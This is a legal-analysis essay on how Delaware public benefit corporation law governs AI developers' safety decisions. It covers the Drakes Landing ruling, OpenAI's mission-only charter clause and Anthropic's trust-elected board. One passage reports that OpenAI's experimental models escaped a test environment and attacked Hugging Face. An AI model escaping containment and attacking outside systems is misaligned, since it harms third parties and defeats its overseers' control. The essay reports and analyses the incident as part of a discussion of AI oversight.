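The safe harbor decided the case. Cook required the plaintiffs to allege specific facts suggesting that the committee did not qualify for it. The plaintiffs conceded that all three members were disinterested, which left two questions.

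One question was whether the committee was informed. Section 365(b) does not define "informed", so Cook considered two possible standards. Under the business judgment rule, the plaintiffs would have needed to show gross negligence, which they admitted they could not do. Under enhanced scrutiny, they would have needed to show that the committee's efforts to inform itself were unreasonable.

The plaintiffs failed there too, because they had complained only about the search for a better price. Cook reasoned that PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, so a plaintiff has to allege an unreasonable failure on all three. "Public benefit" appeared once in the complaint, in a description of what kind of company MPower was. When the plaintiffs later argued in a brief that the committee had not balanced anything, Cook rejected the argument as too late and unsupported. He pointed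 out twice that they could have asked for MPower's records before suing.

With 85% of the stock, the funds could easily outvote everyone else on whether MPower should remain a PBC. The plaintiffs would have had a better argument if they had questioned whether the committee considered what two funds with no stated commitment to students would do with that power. That argument might still have failed, since a bankrupt lender couldn't help students either, but it would at least have addressed the balancing requirement.

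The remaining question was whether any person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved the deal. Cook read these words as a test for waste. They closely follow the formula Delaware courts already used to define waste, so the legislature had probably meant to borrow it. In Sidley's account, he called the standard "extreme and rarely satisfied," because it is met only if the company received essentially nothing for what it gave up. MPower had received money it urgently needed, and the plaintiffs had not argued waste.

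The waste reading matters a great deal for safety commitments because it limits the judge to asking whether the board's decision was close to a giveaway. If the phrase had meant only "unreasonable," the judge could have weighed the $3 billion against the risk and disagreed with the board.

The claim against the funds also failed, because the safe harbor treats a director's duties as satisfied, so there was no breach for the funds to have aided. The exculpation clause, by contrast, blocks damages but does not remove the breach. In the release-delay example, a stockholder might sue an outside testing group that had urged the board to delay the release, or an investor that had urged it to go ahead. If the safe harbor protects the directors, it should also defeat a claim that the testing group or the investor aided a breach.

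### The limits of the ruling

Law firms welcomed the decision, and some have an interest in it. Morris Nichols, which published *Chancery Dismisses Stockholder Challenge to PBC Change-of-Control Financing* (2026), represented Tilden Park, and most of the other firms advise boards. The firms generally agree that the decision helps directors, but they also advise directors to keep careful records. Wachtell Lipton warns in a memo on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), that PBC status is "not a free pass."

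*Drakes Landing* is a trial court's ruling on a complaint, made before the parties exchanged evidence. No one seems to have appealed. Sidley's account from September does not mention an appeal, and a party that loses in the Court of Chancery normally has only 30 days to file one. The Delaware Supreme Court has therefore not considered these issues and could rule differently in another case.

The plaintiffs' concessions and narrow complaint also made the case easy for Cook, and better-prepared plaintiffs might get further. The discussion of *Revlon* was not strictly necessary to the result, and Morrison Foerster treats it as a signal of what courts may do rather than as binding law.

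The rule in section 365(c) applies only "in the absence of a conflict of interest." Cook noted that the statute does not specify whose conflict counts, and he left that question open too. If one director of an AI developer owned part of a rival and stayed out of the vote, the other directors would expect to keep their protection. That reading seems sensible, but no court has adopted it. Cook repeated that a director is not conflicted merely because the other party to a deal put them on the board. He did not consider whether the funds were controlling stockholders with duties of their own.

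The MPower case has limited relevance to AI companies mainly because the directors did not sacrifice profit for the public. They accepted expensive financing to keep the company in business, which was good for the students and arguably for the stockholders too. No Delaware court has yet ruled on PBC directors who knowingly turned down billions of dollars because they thought doing so would make the public safer.

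### The release-delay example in both directions

Suppose the developer in the example is a listed PBC whose stated benefit is the safe development of AI. After the failed test, its directors read the results and the engineers' repair plan, and estimate what the delay will cost. They discuss the people a faulty model could hurt and the customers who will have to wait, then vote for the delay. They record in the minutes that they do not expect the company to recover the money and are acting for the public.

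A hedge fund with far more than the $2 million in stock that section 367 requires might sue the directors for neglecting its financial interests. If the board's minutes show that it considered the money and decided that something else mattered more, they would give the fund a real case at Meta. In a public benefit corporation, the same minutes are close to ideal for the directors, and the fund would almost certainly lose.

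Suppose instead that the same directors vote to release the model on schedule. They have read the same papers, but a rival is about to launch a similar model. They decide that extra monitoring will control most of the risk, that hospitals and security teams need the model now, and that $3 billion is too much to give up. A campaigner who owns $2 million in stock sues them for neglecting the public.

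| Safe harbor test | Hedge fund's suit over the delay | Campaigner's suit over the release |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision informed? | Yes. The directors studied the test, the repair and the cost. | Yes. They studied the same papers. |
| Was it disinterested? | Yes. Directors who own stock lost money too. | Yes. Directors who own stock gained, but that alone is not a conflict. |
| Could a person of sound judgment approve it? | Yes. The company still has the model and can sell it later. | Yes. The company took in $3 billion. |

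The campaigner's claim that the directors struck the wrong balance would fail for the same reasons as the hedge fund's. She might be right that they gave too little weight to the danger, but the court would not reweigh it. The broken promise could still expose the company to other claims, such as from customers or regulators, and a Delaware court would be very unlikely to protect directors who knew that the release was illegal.

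Cook's approach to the word "informed" could make both suits even harder. Morrison Foerster points out that, read literally, it would let directors defend themselves by showing that they had looked into any one of the three interests. A board could then defeat the hedge fund's suit after studying only the danger, or the campaigner's after studying only the revenue. That would leave very little of the balancing requirement. A court might well reject this reading if a complaint described in detail how the directors had refused to look at a failed test, because that refusal looks like gross negligence under any standard.

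This deference protects a decision to release a model slightly more than a decision to withhold one. Waste depends on what the company received, and a release that earns revenue gives it something. If a board permanently shelved a finished model for the public's sake, a stockholder could argue that the company had received nothing, if only benefits to the company itself count. The directors would answer that promoting the stated benefit is one of the company's purposes, so progress toward it cannot be worthless. That answer seems right, since otherwise directors could be held liable for choosing the public benefit that the statute requires them to weigh. But *Drakes Landing* did not address the question, and a careful board would also record any commercial advantage it honestly expected.

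PBC status thus gives directors a good defense if stockholders sue them for being cautious, but it does not make them cautious. PBC directors who prefer revenue are legally almost as free to pursue it as the directors of an ordinary corporation. A stockholder who objects to either decision would usually do better to try to replace the board than to sue for breach of fiduciary duty, and people outside the company can do neither.

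## OpenAI's charter clause on safety decisions

PBC directors ordinarily decide for themselves how much weight to give profit. But the charter of OpenAI Group PBC, which runs OpenAI's business, requires its directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security.

### How the clause came about

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, under an operating agreement that put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 it announced a plan to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control.

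The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. A group of former employees, lawyers and campaigners thought this was not enough. Their letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025), pointed out that a PBC's directors only have to balance the mission against profit, so even a director chosen by the nonprofit might decide in favor of profit. The group asked for a charter that put the mission first in every decision.

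The charter clause covers only safety and security. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, after both attorneys general had agreed not to object. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26% of OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

### What the directors may consider

The directors of OpenAI Group must "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise," and may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." These terms appear in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which the state signed with the nonprofit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) has nearly the same wording.

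The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Delaware's announcement adds that the mission includes developing and distributing AGI safely, but OpenAI's short version omits this. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argued in Fortune (2026) that the company's changes to its mission statement signal that it now values profits more than safety. These changes probably have little effect on the clause, because the memorandum ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to the summary OpenAI currently publishes.

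A mission this broad does not always favor caution. A director could vote to release a medical model early because sick people need it, or argue that revenue pays for research the mission depends on, or that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. The clause seems to allow these arguments because they are about the mission. A court would struggle to distinguish them from ordinary concern for the share price.

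The boundaries of "safety and security" are also unclear. Not For Private Gain (2026) complains in a September update on OpenAI's first year under the agreements that the company has not published its interpretation. The clause surely covers a vote on releasing a model that failed a safety test, but it might not cover a vote on the safety team's budget or a contract with the Pentagon. The memorandum extends the clause to everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does in that role, so the committee can probably bring a borderline decision under the clause by taking it up.

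### The nonprofit's powers

The clause would do little if investors could replace the directors or delete it. Several other terms make that difficult.

| Term | What it gives the Foundation | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Class N common stock | The sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them | The Foundation's board may give up the stock |
| Written approval | A veto over changes to the charter's public-benefit article, a sale of the company, new stock that votes on directors, and charter or bylaw changes that single out the Class N holder for harm | The Foundation can consent, and the veto lasts only while it holds Class N stock |
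| Safety and Security Committee | An approval right over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security | The contract and the 2024 board resolution that define the committee's powers are not public |

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that other stockholders cannot appoint directors but can remove them by a two-thirds vote. They may remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Based on stakes in October 2025, if the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. The Foundation would choose the replacement for any director they removed.

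The mission-only clause is in the charter's public-benefit article, so deleting it requires the Foundation's written approval. The Foundation must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a sale of control, a change to the mission or a cut in the Class N rights. This gives the state time to sue but not a veto. The mission-only clause is not on the list of changes that require notice, but the attorney general would presumably argue that deleting it breaks the memorandum, which describes the clause as part of the charter.

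The Safety and Security Committee may be the strongest of these protections. It belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, although he can attend its meetings and see its papers. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said its requests for more information had held up models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

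### The release-delay example at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI is the developer whose model fails the test. In an ordinary PBC, directors who vote for the delay should record that they considered its financial effects and decided that public safety mattered more. At OpenAI, minutes like these could be evidence that the directors broke the charter.

If a court later struck down the clause, a stockholder might argue that directors who had ignored the cost of a delay entirely were not properly informed. Directors would probably be safest if the minutes showed that they knew what the delay would cost and, as the charter requires, gave that cost no weight.

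The clause has more effect on a vote to release. An ordinary PBC's board may ship the model with extra monitoring because it decides that $3 billion is too much to give up. OpenAI's directors may not ship it for that reason. They would have to believe that releasing the model on schedule was better for humanity.

### Whether the clause is valid

No Delaware court has decided whether a public benefit corporation's charter can bar directors from considering profit in certain kinds of decisions.

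An investor would start with section 365(a), which requires directors to balance three interests and makes no exception for companies whose charters say otherwise. The legislature wrote such an exception into section 365(c), on exculpation, so its absence from section 365(a) looks deliberate. The investor would also cite Cook's reasoning in *Drakes Landing* that PBC directors cannot make price their only goal in a sale, and argue that the same logic bars them from making the mission their only goal.

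OpenAI would rely on the freedom Delaware gives companies in writing their charters. Under section 141(a), the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and the memorandum describes the clause as consistent with that section. Section 102(b)(1) lets a charter define, limit and regulate the directors' powers. The Delaware Supreme Court read section 102(b)(1) broadly in *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi* (2020), when it upheld charter provisions that required certain securities suits to be filed in federal court.

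But section 102(b)(1) does not cover provisions that are "contrary to the laws of this State," so the question is again whether the clause conflicts with section 365(a). OpenAI could argue that the balancing requirement applies to the business as a whole, and that its directors still weigh stockholders' interest in profit when they set prices, build data centers and choose most products. The investor would answer that section 365(b) protects directors' balancing in "a decision," which suggests that they must balance each time.

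OpenAI's better argument may be that the investor's reading would give PBCs less freedom than ordinary corporations to bind themselves to safety commitments. If Laster's comments on charters in *McRitchie* are right, an ordinary corporation such as Meta could bar itself from releasing models that fail a safety test. It would be strange for a company to lose that freedom by becoming a PBC, a form the legislature created for businesses that want to serve the public.

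Investors also had notice, because the charter is public and the old subsidiary's operating agreement had put the mission first for years. A judge is unlikely to have much sympathy for an investor who bought stock on those terms and then objected to them. However, if a charter clause violates the statute, stockholders cannot make it lawful by agreeing to it.

A court would probably uphold the clause, but the lack of an exception in section 365(a) and the reasoning in *Drakes Landing* give an investor a respectable argument against it. Some specialists have assumed that such clauses are valid. Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who wrote a book on becoming a PBC, signed the May 2025 letter, which cited section 102(b)(1) and treated balancing as a default that a charter could change. The letter was also advocacy, because Dorff and the other signatories were asking for such a clause.

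### What an investor would gain

While OpenAI remains private, plaintiffs would need the 2% stake that section 367 requires for balancing claims. At the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Microsoft and perhaps a few other investors could meet the threshold. A smaller holder might argue that a suit over the charter's validity is not a suit to enforce the balancing requirement, but that argument looks weak because the claim depends on the requirement.

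An investor who won would not get much. The directors would go back to ordinary balancing, and under the PBC safe harbor they could consider the $3 billion and still vote for the same delay. They would be very unlikely to owe damages for following their own charter in good faith.

The committee could also halt the release itself. Its members act for the Foundation, a nonprofit, so section 365(a) does not apply to them in that role, and the memorandum commits the Foundation's directors to advancing the mission. Since 2024, section 122(18) of the corporation statute has let a company give a stockholder approval rights by contract, if the same term would be lawful in a charter. A power to approve or block a release does not require OpenAI Group's directors to ignore anyone's interests, so it avoids the main objection to the clause.

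The investor might then accuse the Foundation of abusing its position as controlling stockholder. But the Foundation would lose money from the delay too. If the lost profit were $330 million, the Foundation's share of the loss, at its original 26% stake, would be about $86 million.

### Who could enforce the clause

Suppose OpenAI's directors release the failed model because they want the $3 billion, and say so in an email. A stockholder could sue them for breaking the charter, but most stockholders would have profited from the release. Users and the public cannot sue to enforce the charter.

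The Foundation could remove the directors the same day. It could also sue as a stockholder, since its stake is far above the 2% required. However, nearly all the people who would make either decision also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be judging their own conduct.

That leaves the attorneys general. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could act if the Foundation's directors failed to remove OpenAI Group directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. They would claim that the Foundation's directors had neglected their own duties.

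It is less clear whether a state could sue OpenAI Group's directors for ignoring the clause. Latsonas (2026) writes in *The Punctilio of Humanity* that attorneys general have general oversight of both nonprofits and public benefit corporations (PBCs). In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain took the narrower view that they have no direct authority over a PBC board that puts profit first unless the board commits a crime. The narrower view fits Delaware's statute better. The two views may differ partly because California uses "public benefit corporation" for a type of nonprofit that its attorney general supervises.

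California also has the memorandum, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum provides that the charter contains the clause, but it contains no separate promise that the directors will obey it. The state could rely instead on the Foundation's promises to advance the mission and keep control of OpenAI Group. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so a judge would have to decide the remedy.

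A spokesman for Delaware's attorney general told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this kind of state intervention in a company's charter "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals. Delaware hired an outside law firm and financial analysts to help review OpenAI, and it would probably also need outside help to judge whether a model was safe to release.

### Overlapping boards

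The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. These nine owe duties to a charity while running a company whose investors expect large returns. The memorandum requires them to take yearly training on the difference between the two roles.

OpenAI defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. This is reasonable because two hostile boards could keep a company from acting in an emergency. But the attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control so that it could overrule the business, and directors who sit on both boards would rarely overrule their own decisions.

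The memorandum required OpenAI to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company's first year under the agreements, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent."

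The same critics object to directors' business interests. Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain found that six of the Foundation's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card* adds a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Chief executive Sam Altman and director Adam D'Angelo both owned stock in Cerebras. These ties could help a plaintiff argue that a director was not disinterested, but they do not show that anyone voted for profit over safety.

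The Foundation has its own financial reason to favor speed. Besides its stake in OpenAI Group, it holds a warrant (a right to buy more stock at a set price) that pays off if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee's decisions about releases.

### The first year

Not For Private Gain's September update checks 20 commitments and finds no definite breach. It rates five as compliant, eight as presumably compliant, and four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due. It calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on the other three: the mission-only clause, the resources that OpenAI Group owes the Foundation, and the board's independence.

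Its case for doubting the clause rests mainly on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required." The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

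This is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weak evidence that anyone broke the clause. The clause covers directors, but employees seem to have made these decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the board or the committee heard about the earlier warnings. Even if they did, they may have misjudged the danger without considering profit. A clause about what directors may consider is hard to enforce because a board can make the same decision out of carelessness or greed.

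The committee's resources are a more practical worry. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have staff to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization." He was answering a question about research staff, so his remarks may be less revealing than they sound. OpenAI does not seem to have answered either group of critics point by point.

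### What the attorneys general have done

When the restructuring closed, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). His office opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on September 30, 2026. On November 16, he sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group.

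The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the memorandum. This choice makes sense for the state because it can try to prove that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public without showing what any director was thinking. Unfair competition law also carries penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

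OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is true, the state would find it even harder to learn what directors discussed before a release.

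Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a year after approving the restructuring, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026). As of early December, neither state appears to have asked a court to enforce the mission-only clause.

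## Anthropic's trust-elected board as a listed company

OpenAI's charter limits what directors may consider in a safety decision. Anthropic's directors balance profit against other interests, as the directors of any PBC do. The company relies instead on who its directors are, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of them. An investor might challenge OpenAI's clause under section 365(a), but could hardly challenge Anthropic's arrangement that way, because the section covers how directors decide, not who elects them.

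Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion before fees, and the offering closed the next day. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, paid another $26.0 billion for nonvoting stock at the same price. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the public offering at $81.3 billion, which excludes the shares underwriters had an option to buy.

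The listing lowered the ownership threshold for suing under section 367 to $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. But the stockholders who can now sue have almost no power to vote the directors out.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's October 26 registration statement lists five classes of stock, three of which carry votes but no right to a share of the profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
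|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | An LLC owned by the seven co-founders, with a single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, with a single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
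| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general vote covers stockholder proposals and the election of directors the trust does not choose. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of these votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

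Selling more stock to the public does not dilute the Class F share, and each co-founder can keep a say in how the LLC votes even after giving away 98% of their stock. If no majority of the co-founders agrees on a vote, the LLC casts the Class F votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders as members for 90 days. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date.

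The employees' Class E share is the least familiar of the five. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a vote on "specified protections." Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so employees would probably take part through Class E.

### Who fills the seven seats

In October, just before the listing, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong described how Anthropic filled its seven board seats (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

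| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Directors in October 2026 | Who elects them under the listing documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common stockholders | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president | The general vote, which the founders control |
| 1 | Preferred stockholders | Yasmin Razavi | Presumably the general vote |
| 4 | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy | The trust, with additional approvals for one seat |

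Hastings is the Netflix founder whose independence the pension fund unsuccessfully challenged in *United Food*. Liddell worked in the first Trump White House, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth trust seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

Because one board seat was vacant, the trust's three directors were not a majority of the six in office, and the charter in force in October let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. In the release-delay example, Dario Amodei could have released the model even if all three trust-elected directors had voted for the delay. The trust can fix this by filling the seat, but it had left the seat open for about five months.

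An empty seat also helps plaintiffs. To sue without first asking the board, they would have to disqualify only three directors instead of four.

The trust has five seats, and four were occupied in October. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, joined over the summer, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They hold no equity in Anthropic, according to the company's announcement of Bernanke's appointment.

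Because the trust picks most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Public stockholders could then contest the seats the trust does not fill, but only some of them each year.

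### Who can delay a release

Anthropic says in the filing that its Frontier Red Team, an internal testing group, checks each model before release for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. A board committee on safety and risk, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, helps oversee this work.

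The Responsible Scaling Policy is more specific about who decides. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that Anthropic assesses a model's dangers in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans for developing or deploying the model.

Under these rules, the two executives could apparently order the 90-day delay in the example without a vote by the board or the trust. That would be quick, but neither the PBC safe harbor nor an exculpation clause would protect them as officers in a derivative suit. Dario Amodei is also a director, but a plaintiff would argue that he had acted as chief executive. With $3 billion at stake, he would be safer if the full board reviewed the test results and voted for the delay.

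The board and the trust must both explicitly approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little danger, given the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose.

Suppose Anthropic's model fails the test, a rival is about to launch a similar one, and the executives want to release theirs on schedule. If their main reason is that the rival's model will create the danger anyway, they need approval from both bodies. If they say that extra monitoring will control most of the risk, they apparently don't need that approval. Executives could therefore avoid the approvals by changing the reason they give. Sharma asks who ensures that Anthropic obtains the approvals in time, and how the company would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

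The approval rule gives the trust an unusually direct say in a release. Ordinarily, if the board released the failed model, the trustees could replace the directors they had elected, but customers would already be using the model by then. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states in the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

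Sharma also suggests that before approving any launch, boards ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including which bills would continue and what would happen to cash. Anthropic could easily survive the delay in the example. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so $3 billion would be about 2% of its cash. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would make a series of such delays much harder to afford.

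### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic made a much firmer promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It committed to pause training more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with a weaker one. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a commitment to delay, mainly for when Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

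Anthropic's main explanation was that if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also said that safety tests often give unclear results and that governments had been slow to act. It does not appear to have mentioned stockholder suits or directors' duties.

This is only slight evidence against the idea that fiduciary duty weakened the policy, because companies rarely publish their lawyers' advice and the change came just over three months before Anthropic confidentially filed for its public offering. It would have been hard to get investors to accept an unconditional promise to stop work, whatever the law required. Still, because Anthropic was already a PBC, its directors would have had a strong defense if they had kept the old promise.

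The change could slightly help a stockholder who objects to a delay. Under the 2023 policy, directors could say they had only done what the company publicly promised. If they now delay a model while rivals are ahead, a plaintiff can reply that the policy gave them a choice. The safe harbor should still protect that choice, but the directors would have to explain it.

### What Anthropic told investors

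Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the company also warns that stockholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

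Anthropic first warns investors about profit on the cover, where it describes the balancing requirement. That description and the passage on delaying or withholding models give buyers fair notice that the company may give up revenue for safety. Other listed PBCs, such as the insurer Lemonade, have gone further by telling investors to expect derivative suits over how directors balance competing interests.

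None of this waives the directors' duties. A board that failed to read the test results, or that had a personal interest in the delay, would face the same legal risk with or without a warning on the cover.

To show bad faith, a hedge fund that bought at $83 and sued after a 90-day delay would have to argue that the directors knew they were betraying their stockholders. The directors would answer that they had followed a process the company described before the fund invested. The price the fund paid presumably already reflected the chance of such a delay. The company's description would also undercut a claim that Anthropic had hidden the risk, unless it misstated how the process works.

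The fund would also struggle to get internal records, since a delay that matches the prospectus gives little reason to suspect wrongdoing.

### Enforcing the trust agreement

Anthropic first published the trust agreement when it filed for the listing. The trust is what Delaware lawyers call a purpose trust, which exists to serve a goal and has no ordinary beneficiaries who could sue the trustees. The agreement therefore has to state who may enforce it.

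The trustees with voting rights, the company and the founders' LLC each have their own right to do so. Sharma describes a demanding threshold for outside stockholders. An investor or group must hold at least 10% of the voting power of what the agreement calls "Non-Trust Voting Shares." They must have held it continuously for at least a year and must stay above 10% until the lawsuit ends. The count excludes shares that trustees own and the founders' Class F share.

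If the shares in that count were worth $1 trillion, a 10% stake would cost $100 billion, or 50,000 times the $2 million a stockholder needs for a balancing claim. Nobody who first bought stock in the offering can qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google could not count their Class N shares, which normally have no votes. A group that barely met the threshold might lose its right to continue the suit if one member sold, or if Anthropic issued enough new voting stock.

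Suppose the trustees left two of their director seats empty for years because the founders preferred it that way. Those who could most easily sue would be the trustees, who made the decision, and the company and the founders, who benefited from it. A very large fund might be able to act, but probably no one else outside the company could.

The threshold applies only to enforcing the trust agreement. A stockholder who thinks the directors breached their duties can still bring an ordinary derivative suit or, if they hold $2 million of stock, a balancing claim.

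### The same duties, and possibly two controllers

Trust-elected directors owe the same duties as the other directors. They must weigh stockholders' financial interests and may not vote for a delay simply because the trustees want one. If a trust-elected director wrote in an email that the trustees had told them to vote that way, a plaintiff could use that email as evidence of a breach.

Being elected by the trust does not make the directors conflicted, however. The judge's reasoning in *Drakes Landing* about directors chosen by the other party to a deal applies even more clearly to directors chosen by a trust that makes no money from Anthropic. If the directors read the test results and consider all three interests, a suit over the delay should fail as it would at any other PBC.

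The founders and the trust may each count as a controlling stockholder under Delaware's 2025 definition, because the founders' LLC has 50.1% of the general vote and the trust chooses most directors. Having two controllers would be odd, and a judge might decide that only one of them actually controlled the company.

The label would matter little in the release-delay example. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, so a costly delay would hurt them too. A plaintiff might point out that they have promised to donate 80% of their equity and would personally bear only a fifth of the loss. That makes them less sensitive to the share price, but they would still gain nothing from the delay that other stockholders would not. Their position would be weaker if they rejected a generous offer for the company mainly to keep their own votes.

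### Whether the trust would overrule management

Anthropic argues that somebody without a financial stake should have real power over the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company insulated the trustees from financial interest so that they could balance the public's interests with those of stockholders. Anthropic justifies the founders' votes differently, calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." These arguments are compatible as long as the founders remain careful. If they don't, the trust has to act against people who hold most of the other votes.

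Anthropic also plans to report on its public benefit every year, which is more often than the law requires. Its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's progress toward five goals, the first of which is solving the technical problems of AI safety, and ends with a commentary from the trust. But Anthropic chose the goals, and experts told AP that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society (ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026)).

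Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, sees the PBC form mainly as protection against a bid like Elon Musk's for Twitter. In his example, directors distrust the buyer but feel their duties require them to accept an offer far above what the company is worth. He says a public benefit charter is meant to avoid this. Anthropic has little need of this protection for now, because a bidder could not win a stockholder vote without the founders, but it would become important after the Class F share lapses.

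Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. She asks whether American developers will loosen their safeguards if Chinese models with fewer restrictions take their customers. The balancing requirement would probably not stop Anthropic's directors from loosening the company's safeguards.

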